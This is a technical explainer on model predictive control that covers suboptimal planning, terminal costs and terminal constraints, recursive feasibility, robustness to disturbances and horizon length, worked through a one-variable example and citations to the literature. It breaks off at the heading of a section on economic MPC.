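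Rawlings and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure called **suboptimal MPC**. After each step, the controller drops the action it just applied and adds the action the terminal controller would take at the end of the plan. This shifted plan is the **warm start** for the optimisation software, which tries to improve it in the time available. If the software finds no improvement, the controller uses the warm start unchanged.

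In the one-number example with N = 2 and a terminal cost of 40x², let the terminal controller be u = −1.6x. Starting from x = 1, a controller that optimises its first plan and afterwards only shifts and extends it has a total cost of 31.41. Reoptimising at every step reduces this to 31.34. The quality of the first plan matters much more. If the controller starts with a plan to do nothing for one step and then follow u = −1.6x, and never improves it, the state still converges to zero but the total cost is about 128. A guarantee of stability therefore implies little about performance.

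Suboptimal plans complicate the proof because their cost depends on which plan the controller is using as well as on the state, whereas the optimal cost depends only on the state. Rawlings and colleagues therefore treat the state and the warm start as one larger state and show that the plan's cost is a Lyapunov function for it.

The procedure must also rule out wasteful plans near the target. A controller could start very close to the target with a plan that moves the state far away and then back. The plan's cost would fall at every step and the state would eventually converge, but the system would not have stayed close. The procedure therefore requires that a warm start inside the terminal set cost no more than F(x). When a shifted plan fails this test, the controller can instead plan to follow the terminal controller from the current state, which always passes.

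### Terminal costs that account for limits

Limits on the action make a quadratic terminal cost too low away from the target. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1 in the one-number example. At x = 0.9, the terminal cost 31.32x² is 25.37. The optimal linear rule would choose u = −1.364, but the strongest permitted action is −1. That action has a stage cost of 10.81 and leads to x = 0.8, where the terminal cost is 20.04. These add up to 30.85, which is more than 25.37, so the decrease condition fails.

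The shortfall has a simple form. If the controller departs from the linear rule by an amount w, so that u = −1.516x + w, then

x² + 10u² + 31.32(2x + u)² = 31.32x² + 41.32w²

Each departure adds 41.32w² to the cost. At x = 0.9, w is 0.364, so the departure adds 5.48, the difference between 25.37 and 30.85. The standard remedy is to use the quadratic cost only where the linear rule stays within the limits, here between about −0.66 and 0.66, and to forbid plans that end outside that range.

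*On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (Mulagaleti, Houska and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term to the terminal cost to account for departures from the linear rule. The method applies to linear systems. It surrounds the state with a polytope, a region with flat sides, and assigns a permitted action to each corner. For states between the corners, it blends these actions. The next state then lies in a smaller polytope, closer to an inner region where the linear rule satisfies the limits. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the polytopes shrink towards this region, and the departures at the corners shrink by the same factor.

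The reserve is a weight Θ times the squares of these departures. After one step, the squares have shrunk to β² times their former size, which frees a fraction 1 − β² of the reserve. In the one-number example, this is enough to pay for the departure if

Θ ≥ 41.32/(1 − β²)

With β = 0.95, Θ must be at least 424. The decrease condition then holds for x between about −0.98 and 0.98, compared with ±0.66 for the standard design. This range can't be made much wider, because no controller can bring the state to zero from 1 or beyond. Where the linear rule respects the limits, the controller can choose polytopes that need no reserve, and the terminal cost then equals the true cost-to-go. Further out, the terminal cost is piecewise quadratic, with a formula that changes from one region to the next.

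Mulagaleti and colleagues compared their design with two earlier ones on an unstable system with two state variables. With a horizon of one step, their controller's average cost was 13.5% above the optimum. The earlier designs, from 2013 and 2024, had costs 70% and 54% above the optimum, even after the researchers enlarged the regions where those designs worked. The new design's planning problems took about 5 to 6 milliseconds to solve, compared with 3.5 to 4 for the earlier designs.

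Their second test used a linear model of a chemical reactor whose concentrations change quickly and whose temperatures change slowly. The new controller needed a horizon of 15 steps to handle every starting state from which the reactor could stay within its limits, while the standard design needed about 62. The shorter problem had 110 unknowns instead of 372, and the controller's cost averaged about 5% above the optimum. Mulagaleti and colleagues report a 67.6% saving in computation time, but the solution times they quote, 3.8 milliseconds against 6, amount to a saving of only about 37%.

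In the two-variable example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.999 greatly enlarged the set of starting states the controller could handle. But a β close to 1 frees little of the reserve at each step, so Θ has to be very large and the terminal cost overstates the cost-to-go by more. From one starting state, the cost exceeded the optimum by about 2% at β = 0.6 and by 5.7% at β = 0.999.

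## What does a terminal constraint add, and what does it cost?

Most terminal costs meet the decrease condition only near the target. A terminal constraint therefore requires every plan to end in a terminal set Ω where the condition holds. If the model is accurate and nothing disturbs the system, the constraint also ensures that the controller never runs out of valid plans. But the controller can start from fewer states, and a badly chosen constraint can force it into high-cost actions or make it fragile.

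### Why most terminal costs hold only near the target

Far from the target, the usual quadratic terminal cost is too low because the action is limited, as happens at x = 0.9 in the one-number example. If the system is nonlinear, the linear model behind that cost also becomes inaccurate there.

When u must stay between −1 and 1, no terminal cost can meet the condition at x = 1 or beyond, because no controller can bring the state back to zero from there. A one-step planner with no terminal cost or constraint can easily enter this region. From x = 0.6, it chooses u = 0 because its plan doesn't count the next state, and the state moves to 1.2.

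Stable linear systems with limits only on their actions are an exception. Rawlings and colleagues show that the terminal controller for such a system can do nothing, which is always within the limits. For x⁺ = 0.5x + u with the usual stage cost, the total stage cost of doing nothing forever is (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …)x², or about 1.33x². With this total as the terminal cost, the decrease condition holds from every state, so no terminal constraint is needed.

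Mayne (2015) points out in *Robust and Stochastic MPC* that a terminal constraint, where one is necessary, applies to the plan and not to the system. The end of the plan keeps moving forward, so the system does not have to be in Ω after N steps.

### Recursive feasibility

A controller has **recursive feasibility** if its planning problem, once solvable, stays solvable at every later step. The trolley's controller in the earlier example lacked this property, since it found two valid plans and then none.

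The terminal set Ω provides recursive feasibility if all its states respect the limits and it is **control invariant**, which means that from every state in Ω, some permitted action keeps the next state in Ω. The proof uses the same shifted plan as the stability proof. After the first step, the unused actions of the old plan still respect every limit and lead to x(N) in Ω. Because Ω is control invariant, some permitted action v keeps the next state in Ω, so adding v to the end gives a valid plan of N steps. The same argument applies at every later step.

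This proof doesn't use costs, and the plans need not be optimal. The controller only has to find a first plan, and it can then always construct another.

In the one-number example with |u| ≤ 1, the interval from −c to c is control invariant for any c up to 1, but not for larger c, and the guarantee then fails. Suppose plans must end between −1.5 and 1.5, and a one-step planner starts at 1.2. The action u = −1 takes the state to 1.4, so a valid plan exists. From 1.4, however, even u = −1 leads to 1.8, so the planner has no valid plan.

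Control invariance also means that a longer horizon never rules out a starting state that a shorter one allows. If the system can reach Ω in N − 1 steps, it can stay there for one more step and so be in Ω at step N.

Recursive feasibility doesn't imply stability. Suppose a one-step planner has no terminal cost but must keep the next state between −0.66 and 0.66. From 0.6, it chooses the weakest action allowed, u = −0.54, which takes the state to 0.66. It then applies u = −0.66 at every step, just enough to hold the state there. Every planning problem has a solution, but the state never approaches zero and each step costs about 4.8. Adding the terminal cost 31.32x² makes the planner choose u = −0.91 from 0.6, and the state converges to zero at a total cost of 11.3.

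### Ending at the target or in a set

The simplest terminal constraint, often called a **terminal equality constraint**, requires the plan to end exactly at the target. If the system can stay at the target with zero stage cost, the target alone is a control invariant set, and the decrease condition holds there with F = 0. The designer then doesn't have to compute a terminal cost, controller or region.

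The drawback is that the system must be able to reach the target within N steps. In the one-number example, a one-step plan can end at zero only if |2x| ≤ 1, so it must start within 0.5 of zero. A two-step plan must first get within 0.5, so it can start from up to 0.75. If the plan only has to end within 0.66 of zero, where the rule u = −1.516x respects the limits, the range is wider:

| Horizon N | Largest start if the plan ends at zero | Largest start if the plan ends within 0.66 |
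|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.989 |

Both columns approach 1, the limit for any controller. With an exact end point, the planner needs three steps to cover the range it covers in one step with the terminal set.

Requiring the plan to end exactly at zero can also raise the control cost. Without action limits, reaching zero in one step requires u = −2x and has a cost of 41x², compared with an optimum of 31.3x². The excess shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. When the planner replans after every step, the total cost is 31.7x² with a two-step horizon and within 0.1% of the optimum with a three-step horizon. The constraint applies to each plan, not to the path the system actually takes. With a two-step horizon, every plan ends at zero, but the actual state goes from 1 to 0.392, 0.154 and 0.060, and never quite reaches zero.

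Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients*, found the same pattern in simulations of an unstable system resembling an inverted pendulum. Their controller has no explicit model. It predicts from 200 recorded actions and slightly noisy measurements, and the researchers compute the terminal cost and terminal set from the same recording. The table gives the cost over 51 steps:

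| Horizon | Plan ends exactly at the target | Plan ends in a set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.2 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 14.1 |

At horizon 6, requiring an exact end point drove the action to its limit of 4, while the terminal set kept it below 1.3. The exact end point brought the pendulum to its target faster, so a designer who cares mainly about speed might accept the extra effort. Even a small set helped. Shrinking the set by lowering its bound on the terminal cost to a tenth of the full value still gave a cost of 20.5. When Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method with neither a terminal cost nor a terminal set, the system diverged at horizons 6 and 10.

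### Building a terminal set

For a linear system with linear limits, designers commonly use one of two terminal sets. The first is the largest set in which the terminal controller respects all the limits and keeps the state inside the set. This set has flat sides, so the planning problem remains a quadratic program, a standard type that software solves quickly. The second consists of all states where F is below some level. It is an ellipsoid, usually smaller than the first set, and its curved boundary makes the problem somewhat harder to solve, though still convex. With a single state variable, both sets are intervals, and in the one-number example both extend from −0.66 to 0.66.

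Rawlings and colleagues also show that if F is the exact cost-to-go for the problem without limits, the planner follows the optimal linear rule whenever the state is in either of these sets, so the constraint does not worsen performance near the target.

Nonlinear systems need more care because F comes from an approximate model. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, gave a construction that became a standard one. They work in continuous time, where the model gives the state's rate of change:

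1. Approximate the system near the target by a linear model, and design a linear rule u = Kx that stabilises it.
2. Compute a quadratic terminal cost F(x) = xᵀPx, the cost of following this rule forever, but pretend that the state decays more slowly than the linear model predicts. A number κ sets how much more slowly. It must be smaller than the slowest decay rate of the linear model under the rule.
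3. Find the largest level α₁ such that the rule respects the action limits wherever F(x) ≤ α₁.
4. Lower the level to some α ≤ α₁ until the error of the linear model is small enough throughout the region. The terminal set is the region where F(x) ≤ α.

The false assumption in step 2 makes F too high for the linear model, which provides a reserve to cover the model's error. If φ(x) is the difference between the true rate of change and the linear prediction, then under the rule

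dF/dt = −(stage cost) − 2κF(x) + 2xᵀPφ(x)

Step 4 ensures that xᵀPφ(x) is at most κF(x), so the last two terms add up to zero or less. F therefore falls at least as fast as the stage cost accumulates, which is the decrease condition in continuous time. The state can't leave the region, because F would have to rise for it to do so. A suitable region exists if a linear rule can stabilise the linear model, because φ shrinks faster than x near the target.

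The region may be tiny, however. Chen and Allgöwer applied the method to an unstable system with two state variables and an action between −2 and 2. The action limits allowed a level of 12.5. A simple bound on the linear model's error reduced the level to 0.025, which left 0.2% of the area the action limits allowed. Checking the inequality in step 4 by numerical optimisation raised the level to 0.7, or 5.6% of that area. Raising κ from 0.15 to 0.95 also enlarged the region, but raising it closer to its upper limit of 1 shrank the region again and made the terminal cost very steep.

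Chen and Allgöwer then compared their controller with one that had to end exactly at the target and one that had no terminal cost or constraint. Their controller used a horizon of 1.5 time units, and the other two used 3.5. The controller with the exact end point found no first plan from four of the six starting states. From the other two, it needed 5,093 and 5,729 seconds of computation for a ten-unit simulation, while Chen and Allgöwer's controller needed 696 and 570. The controller without terminal conditions took about 1,500 to 1,700 seconds, though Chen and Allgöwer concede that this part of the comparison may be somewhat unfair because engineers can reduce that controller's computing time. It was unstable with a horizon of 1.5. The resulting paths differed little, so the terminal set's advantages here were faster computation and a wider range of usable starting states.

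### Fragility under small disturbances

The proofs so far assume that the system goes exactly where the model predicts. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, raised what is probably the main objection to terminal constraints, which is that a controller may be stable without disturbances but lose its stability under arbitrarily small ones. Their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), attributes such failures to limits on the state, or to terminal constraints combined with short horizons.

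A two-variable system shows how this can happen. Let |x| be the distance of the state from zero and let u lie between 0 and 1:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u)
x₂⁺ = |x|u

The stage cost is |x|², and a two-step planner must end exactly at zero. If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that works is to apply u = 1, which moves the state to (0, |x|), and then u = 0, which moves it to zero. If x₁ is already zero, the planner chooses u = 0 at once. From (1, 1), the state goes to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0).

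Suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to x₁ at every step. After the first action the state is (0.001, 1.41). Because x₁ isn't exactly zero, the planner has to start again with u = 1, which leads back to (0.001, 1.41), and the cycle repeats forever. Each plan is valid and ends at the target after two steps, but the state never gets closer than 1.41. A disturbance of a billionth would have the same effect. Rawlings and colleagues analyse a closed loop that behaves in this way.

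The failure comes from requiring an exact end point over a horizon that leaves only one valid plan. The system is easy to control. Keeping u at ½ reduces |x|² by at least half at each step, so the terminal cost 2|x|² meets the decrease condition everywhere and the planner needs no exact end point. A third step of planning would also help. From (0.001, 1.41), the actions 0, 1 and 0 reach zero, and the first action brings the state within 0.001 of zero.

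In the example, the planner's first action jumps from 1 to 0 when x₁ reaches zero. The 2003 paper reports that such a failure can occur only if both the control rule and the optimal cost have a jump of this kind. It also reports that the failure can't occur in linear systems whose constraint sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted.

The one-number system is of this kind. With N = 1 and a terminal set of ±0.66, the planner can start from anywhere within 0.83 of zero, and its action always brings the predicted state within 0.66 of zero. This leaves a margin of 0.17, so the planner can still find a new plan after any disturbance up to that size. With N = 2, the planner can start from a wider range, but the margin at the edge falls to 0.085. In general, a planner that can start from anywhere within c of zero tolerates disturbances up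 to 1 − c, and no controller could guarantee more over the same range.

Nonlinear systems have no such general protection. Rawlings (2025) said in a lecture that every control system fails under large enough disturbances, but one that fails under small ones is useless in practice. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright were surprised in 2011 that the question had been studied so little, since most industrial MPC software plans without accounting for disturbances.

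### Remedies

Allan, Bates and colleagues showed in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (2016) that a suitable terminal set can itself provide robustness. They keep the terminal constraint strict but define the set as all states where F is below some level, and they replace strict limits on the state with penalties. The terminal controller then moves every state on the set's boundary into its interior. In the one-number example, it takes 0.66 to 0.32. The shifted plan therefore ends with some margin inside the set, so a small disturbance doesn't push its end out. An exact end point leaves no margin. The result also covers suboptimal plans, and even some systems whose optimal cost jumps. It guarantees that the controller can tolerate disturbances up to some size, but that size may be very small.

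**Robust MPC** instead assumes a stated bound on the disturbances and plans for every disturbance within it. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 can affect the one-number system at every step. If the planner fixes its actions in advance, the possible error grows to 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.7. After three steps, the range of possible errors is wider than the terminal set, so no fixed plan is guaranteed to end inside it.

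The planner can avoid this by planning a central path together with a rule for correcting deviations from it. If the correction is −1.516 times the deviation, the deviation never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.484), or 0.194. The corrections may use up to 0.294 of the available action, so the central path can only use actions between −0.706 and 0.706. It must also end within 0.466 of zero. This is a form of **constraint tightening**, which means planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Allan and colleagues trace one such method to Limón, Álamo and Camacho in 2002. The stricter limits exclude some starts and actions that would have been safe without disturbances.

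The terminal set must also be robust, meaning that the terminal controller keeps the state inside it whatever the disturbance. In the example, the worst case from 0.66 is 0.32 + 0.1 = 0.42, so the set is robust. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves for nonlinear systems that, with such a set, the planning problem stays feasible forever under every disturbance within the bound. *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) adds a matching requirement for the terminal cost, which becomes the ordinary requirement when there are no disturbances.

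These guarantees can make a controller slow or complex. Another type of robust MPC minimises the cost under the worst possible disturbances, and Allan and colleagues cite work that found it is slow to compute and often performs poorly. Mayne, one of the founders of the theory, argued in 2015 that some proposals for robust MPC were too complex for the process industries, the largest users of MPC.

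A designer who knows no bound on the disturbances can't guarantee that strict limits on the state will hold. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) penalises violations instead, so that the controller still has a plan after a large shock. Where the designer knows how likely various disturbances are, Mayne describes two other ways to soften the terminal constraint, by requiring the plan to end in the set on average or with at least a stated probability. Softening cannot restore lost control, though. Once the one-number state passes 1, a penalty may give the planner a valid plan, but no plan can bring the state back to zero.

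A change in the system can also invalidate the terminal set. If the one-number system began to multiply its state by 2.5 instead of 2, the point of no return would drop from 1 to 0.67, and the controller could no longer bring back a state of 0.8. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (Zhao, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies linear systems that switch without warning between several known modes. An ordinary invariant terminal set isn't enough for these systems, because a state that is safe in one mode may not be safe in the next. The paper's controller steers the state into a smaller region from which it can continue in any of the modes, and lengthens its horizon after each switch so that the state has time to get there. The guarantee requires the system to stay in each mode for a minimum time.

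## How long must the horizon be if nothing is added at its end?

Many working MPC controllers have neither a terminal cost nor a terminal constraint. *Model Predictive Control with and without Terminal Weight* (Chen, 2020) gives examples from air traffic control, robotics, smart grids and autonomous driving. These controllers rely on a long enough horizon for stability. Theorists can calculate a horizon that guarantees stability, but it is often many times longer than the system needs.

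### Why engineers leave terminal conditions out

The main reason to omit terminal costs and constraints is the work of designing them. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, point out that this work gets harder when the target changes during operation or when the controller updates its model as it runs. The standard construction from a linear model is simple, but the terminal sets it produces are often very small.

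Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, adds that the optimisation problem is simpler without terminal conditions. Terminal constraints are especially awkward for systems with infinitely many state variables, such as the temperature at every point along a rod. Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, used neither a terminal constraint nor a terminal cost in a controller that routes goods through a network. A terminal constraint would have left fewer usable starting states, and a terminal cost would have made it harder to estimate how far the controller's cost exceeds the optimum.

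### A smaller fall in cost is enough

In the standard stability proof, the cost of the best plan falls at each step by at least the stage cost just paid. Without a terminal cost it usually falls by less, but a smaller fall can be enough. Let V_N(x) be the lowest cost of N steps from x, with nothing added at the end. Suppose that for some fraction α between 0 and 1, every step of the closed loop satisfies

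V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − α ℓ(x, u)

where u is the controller's action and x⁺ is the next state. This inequality is the basis of **relaxed dynamic programming**. Adding it up over all steps shows that α times the sum of all stage costs is at most V_N at the start, since V_N can't become negative. Therefore

closed-loop cost ≤ V_N(x)/α ≤ V(x)/α

The second inequality holds because the minimum cost over N steps can't exceed the minimum cost over an infinite horizon. With α = 0.5, for example, the controller's total cost is at most twice the optimum. If the stage cost grows with the distance from the target, the state also converges, as in the standard proof.

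In the one-number example, x⁺ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + 10u², we can calculate α directly. The last state of each plan now has zero cost, so every controller needs a horizon one step longer than its counterpart with a terminal cost of x².

| Horizon N | Planned cost from x = 1 | Planned cost one step later | Stage cost paid | α | Actual total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.67 | 25.53 | 5.01 | negative | infinite |
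| 4 | 24.10 | 17.21 | 14.34 | 0.48 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 29.27 | 10.07 | 20.98 | 0.92 | 32.0 |
| 6 | 30.81 | 7.99 | 23.22 | 0.98 | 31.4 |

The shortest stable horizon is therefore N = 4. Dividing the planned cost for this horizon by α gives 50.1, which equals the actual cost. The bound is exact here because the planned cost falls by the same fraction of the stage cost at every state.

### Calculating a horizon from one number

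For most systems, nobody can calculate V_N exactly. The theory therefore uses a bound. Let ℓ*(x) be the lowest possible stage cost at x, and let γ be a number such that

V_N(x) ≤ γ ℓ*(x)

for every state x and every horizon N. A designer can find such a γ from any rule that brings the system to its target, because V_N can't exceed the total cost of following that rule. In the one-number example, the lowest stage cost is x², with u = 0, and the smallest valid γ is 31.32, the weight in the exact cost-to-go.

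A long horizon then gives stability for the following reasons:

1. At every point of an optimal plan, the remaining cost is at most γ times the next stage cost. Otherwise the plan could switch to a cheaper continuation.
2. Each step therefore uses up at least a fraction 1/γ of the remaining cost. What remains shrinks by a factor of r = 1 − 1/γ or better.
3. After N − 1 steps, the last stage cost is at most γr^(N−1) times the first one, which is tiny if N is large.
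4. The next plan can follow the old one until its last action and then take the best two steps from there. Those two steps cost at most γ times the old plan's last stage cost. If this is small enough, the new plan costs less than the old one.

This argument gives a positive α from N = 213 in the one-number example. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, improve on it by considering every point at which the new plan could depart from the old one. With a single γ, their formula becomes

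α = 1 − (γ − 1)^N / (γ^(N−1) − (γ − 1)^(N−1))

which is positive when

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

For large γ, the right-hand side grows roughly as γ ln γ. With γ = 31.32 it is 107.1, so the formula guarantees stability for N ≥ 108. At N = 108, α is only about 0.03, so the guaranteed upper bound on the cost is 35 times the optimum, although the actual controller is nearly optimal. Guaranteeing a cost of at most twice the optimum would require a horizon of about 130 steps.

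The bound is more useful when γ is small. Schurig and colleagues found γ = 6.4 for a network with five storage points, which gives a minimum horizon of 12. They chose N = 16, for which α is 0.54. In their simulation the controller's cost was 56.5, compared with 112 for the simple routing rule they had used to calculate γ. They still describe the bound as conservative.

### Why the formula gives 108 steps when four are enough

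γ limits the total cost but doesn't determine how that cost is spread over time. In the one-number example, γ is large because the first action has a high cost. The first step accounts for 23.98 of the total of 31.32 from x = 1, and the remaining cost falls by 77% at every step. The same γ would also fit a system whose remaining cost falls by only 3.2% a step, so someone who knows only γ has to plan for the slower system.

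Grüne and colleagues cite a proof for ordinary MPC, which applies one action from each plan. It shows that if their α is negative, some system satisfies the same cost bounds but is unstable under the controller. A better formula would therefore need more information than those bounds.

One way to add information is to use a separate bound γ_i for each horizon of i steps. In the one-number example these are 1, 4.64, 13.67, 24.10, 29.27 and so on. The formula becomes

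α = 1 − (γ_N − 1)P/(1 − P)

where P is the product of the factors (1 − 1/γ_i) for i from 2 to N. This lowers the guaranteed horizon from 108 to 99. The gain is small because all but the first few bounds are close to 31.32. The direct calculation in the table gives 4 because it also uses the path that the state actually takes.

A designer can also change the stage cost. Reducing the action penalty from 10u² to u² lowers γ to 4.24, and the formula then gives a horizon of 7, while the system needs 3. But changing the stage cost changes the controller's objective, so it isn't always acceptable.

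Another option is to apply several actions from each plan before replanning. If the controller applies m actions, the condition for stability with a single γ reduces to

r^m + r^(N−m) < 1

In the one-number example, applying 21 actions at a time lowers the guaranteed horizon from 108 to 43. But the controller then ignores new measurements for 21 steps, which makes it slow to correct for disturbances. Grüne and colleagues studied this case because controllers that communicate over a network may lose messages and have to keep using an old plan.

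Chen proposes a different test, which groups each action with the state it leads to and compares the first stage of the plan with the lowest-cost stage possible after the plan's end. If the new stage costs less than the one that drops out, the total cost falls. For the one-number system, the test proves stability at N = 5, one step more than necessary. But applying it requires knowing the optimal plan from every state, which is easy in this example, where all plans have the same shape, and hard in general. Chen therefore also proposes a controller with an added constraint that limits the cost of the plan's second stage. This controller is stable as long as its planning problem stays feasible.

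### When no horizon is long enough

The theory needs a finite γ, and some systems don't have one. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2026) uses the same system, x⁺ = 2x + u, with a stage cost of u² alone. Setting u = 0 costs nothing, so every optimal plan consists of zeros and the state doubles at every step, whatever the horizon. Adding a terminal cost ax² with any positive a stabilises the system if the horizon is long enough, and for a = 0.01 five steps are enough.

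Limits on the action can have a similar effect. If u must lie between −1 and 1 in the one-number example, the ratio of the cost-to-go to x² is about 70 at x = 0.99 and grows without bound as x approaches 1, so no single γ works for every x from which recovery is possible. With γ = 70, the formula already gives a horizon of about 300.

Limits on the state cause a further problem, because the controller may reach a state from which it can't avoid violating them. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, explain that the basic theory avoids this by assuming that the system can stay within its limits from every permitted state. That assumption is often hard to satisfy. Later work drops it, but usually requires very long horizons.

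### A heavier terminal cost instead of a constraint

A designer who has a suitable terminal cost F but doesn't want the terminal constraint can multiply F by a weight λ of at least 1. Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006) proved in *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* that a large enough λ makes optimal plans end in the terminal set even without the constraint. Removing the constraint helps most when the system has no other limits on its state, because the optimisation then has no constraints that depend on the predicted states and is much easier to solve.

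Let the terminal set Ω contain all states where F is at most c, and suppose that every step outside Ω costs at least d. If an optimal plan ends outside Ω, none of its earlier states can be in Ω either. From a state inside Ω, the rest of an optimal plan costs at most λc, while ending outside would cost more than that. A plan that ends outside therefore pays at least d at each of its N steps and more than λc at the end. So if the lowest cost from some state is no more than

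Nd + λc

the optimal plan from that state must end in Ω. Raising λ by 1 raises this threshold by c, but it adds less than c to the cost of a plan that ends in the interior of Ω. With a large enough λ, the cost of such a plan drops below the threshold.

In the one-number example with actions between −1 and 1, Ω extends to 0.66 on either side of zero, c is 13.6 and d is 0.435. From x = 0.9, two actions of −1 lead to 0.6. Their stage costs total 21.45, and F is 11.3 at 0.6. The threshold requires a weight of about 8.75. The controller chooses the same two actions with a weight of 1, so this requirement is much stricter than necessary here. Limon and colleagues say their formula for the weight is probably conservative.

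Making the weight λ larger than necessary worsens performance. Limon and colleagues reduce this problem by lowering λ as the system approaches its target. At each step they subtract from λ the stage cost just incurred, divided by c, and they return λ to 1 once that weight is sufficient.

### Adding a tail to the plan

Instead of deriving a formula for the terminal cost, a designer can have the computer simulate what happens after the plan ends. Köhler and Allgöwer analyse a method from 2001 that adds the cost of M further steps under a known stabilising rule. The optimiser chooses only the first N actions, so a longer tail doesn't add any unknowns. (Reinforcement learning uses similar simulations, known as rollouts, with rules that may be learned or imperfect.)

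The tail's cost nearly meets the decrease condition. When the plan moves forward one step, the tail gains one stage at its far end. If the rule brings the state towards the target, the cost of this stage shrinks exponentially as M grows.

In the one-number example, suppose the tail follows the mediocre rule u = −1.2x. A controller that plans one step and simulates one more is stable, with a total cost of 41.3 from x = 1. Simulating five steps instead of one lowers the total to 31.6, less than 1% above the optimum. Without a tail or a terminal cost, the controller must plan at least four steps to be stable.

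Köhler and Allgöwer tested the method on a model of four connected water tanks. The tanks settle slowly on their own, but MPC with a short horizon and no terminal conditions can destabilise them. A simple bound on the necessary horizon gave more than 600 steps, or over half an hour at three seconds a step. The sharper formula required 132 steps, even with a weight of 500 at the end of the plan and 20 actions applied at a time. Adding a tail of 25 simulated steps after 5 planned ones, a minute and a half in total, was enough to guarantee stability for a reasonable range of starting states.

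Perez and colleagues later removed the need for a known rule. Their controller optimises the tail together with the rest of the plan and multiplies the tail's stage costs by λ. Suppose MPC with an M-step horizon and no terminal conditions is stable near the target, with some fraction α. Then the weighted cost of an M-step tail meets the decrease condition there if λ is at least 1/α.

For the one-number system, a four-step tail has α = 0.48, so λ must be at least 2.08. With one ordinary step before this tail, the total cost from x = 1 is 32.4. An ordinary five-step plan has a slightly lower total cost of 32.0, so without limits the extra weight does not help in this example.

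The benefit comes when limits apply. Perez and colleagues prove that their controller is stable from any state whose planned cost is below a threshold like the one Limon and colleagues use. This certified region grows with the weight λ until it includes practically every state from which the system can reach the small region near the target within N steps. In a two-variable example, they used 10 ordinary steps and a tail of 6. The smallest permitted λ was 1.31, and they mapped the certified regions for values up to 10,000.

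Their performance guarantee weakens as the region grows, because it limits the closed-loop cost only to λ times the optimum. At a weight of 10,000, this is practically no guarantee. The actual cost may be far lower, but the example maps only the regions, not the cost.

### Are terminal conditions worth the trouble?

In 2013, Mayne argued for using a terminal cost together with an explicit or implicit terminal constraint, and showed that some design requirements can't be met without such a constraint. Terminal conditions also provide a simpler guarantee, since a suitable terminal cost and set give stability at any horizon if the model is accurate. They can also save computation. In the one-number example, a one-step planner with a terminal cost of 40x² has a total cost of 31.7, and a planner without a terminal cost must plan six steps ahead to do better.

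Chen argues against them. For complicated systems in uncertain surroundings, such as autonomous vehicles, it may be impossible to find a terminal cost that covers all future costs. A designer who isn't sure of those costs may choose a terminal cost that is far too high, which makes the controller perform poorly. Many stable controllers also fail the standard conditions. These conditions don't depend on the horizon's length, so they can't help engineers choose it, although engineers often adjust it to make a controller work.

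The one-number example also supports the complaint about usable starting states. With actions between −1 and 1, a two-step planner that must end within 0.66 of zero can start from at most 0.915. If it keeps the terminal cost 31.32x² but drops the constraint, it reaches zero from any start below 1. From 0.95, it applies −1 three times and passes through 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.6. The constraint rules out this start only because getting within 0.66 takes three steps and the planner looks just two steps ahead.

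Chen doesn't think very long horizons are the answer, because in many applications such large problems can't be solved in real time. But short horizons without terminal conditions are risky. In one of Chen's examples, a vehicle would return to its base without any control action. When a controller minimises the vehicle's distance from the base one step ahead, the vehicle moves away, and the distance eventually grows by about 3% a step. With a two-step horizon, the vehicle returns.

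Methods with and without an explicit terminal constraint are more alike than they seem. The proofs by Limon and colleagues and Perez and colleagues show that the plan ends in a suitable terminal set even though nothing forces it to, which amounts to an implicit terminal constraint. The regions they certify are also no larger than those an explicit constraint would allow at the same N. The main advantages of these methods are that they need less design work and no extra constraint in the optimisation. If the system must never cross a strict limit on its state, an explicit terminal set is usually worth the effort because it provides recursive feasibility. If a reliable rule for controlling the system already exists, simulating a tail is often easier.

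## What changes when the aim is to run cheaply rather than to settle at a target?

The controllers described so far had a target where the stage cost was zero, so lowering the cost also moved the state toward the target. In **economic MPC**, the stage cost is money, energy or lost output. Rawlings and colleagues describe a typical stage cost as a sum of raw material and utility prices and product values. This cost need not be lowest at a state where the system can stay, and it may never reach zero.

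Industrial plants usually handle economics and control separately. One program computes the **best steady state**, the cheapest condition that the plant can hold indefinitely, and an MPC controller then tracks it as a target. The controller penalises deviations in both directions, even if one of them is profitable. Economic MPC instead minimises the economic cost directly. *Economic Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, 2022) describes a large application at Stanford University's energy plant, which heats and cools 155 buildings. Every 15 minutes, software optimises the plant's operation over a ten-day forecast of demand, weather and electricity prices. It has run since December 2015 and has cut operating costs by 10% to 15% compared with the best team of trained operators.

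### A battery whose contents are worth nothing

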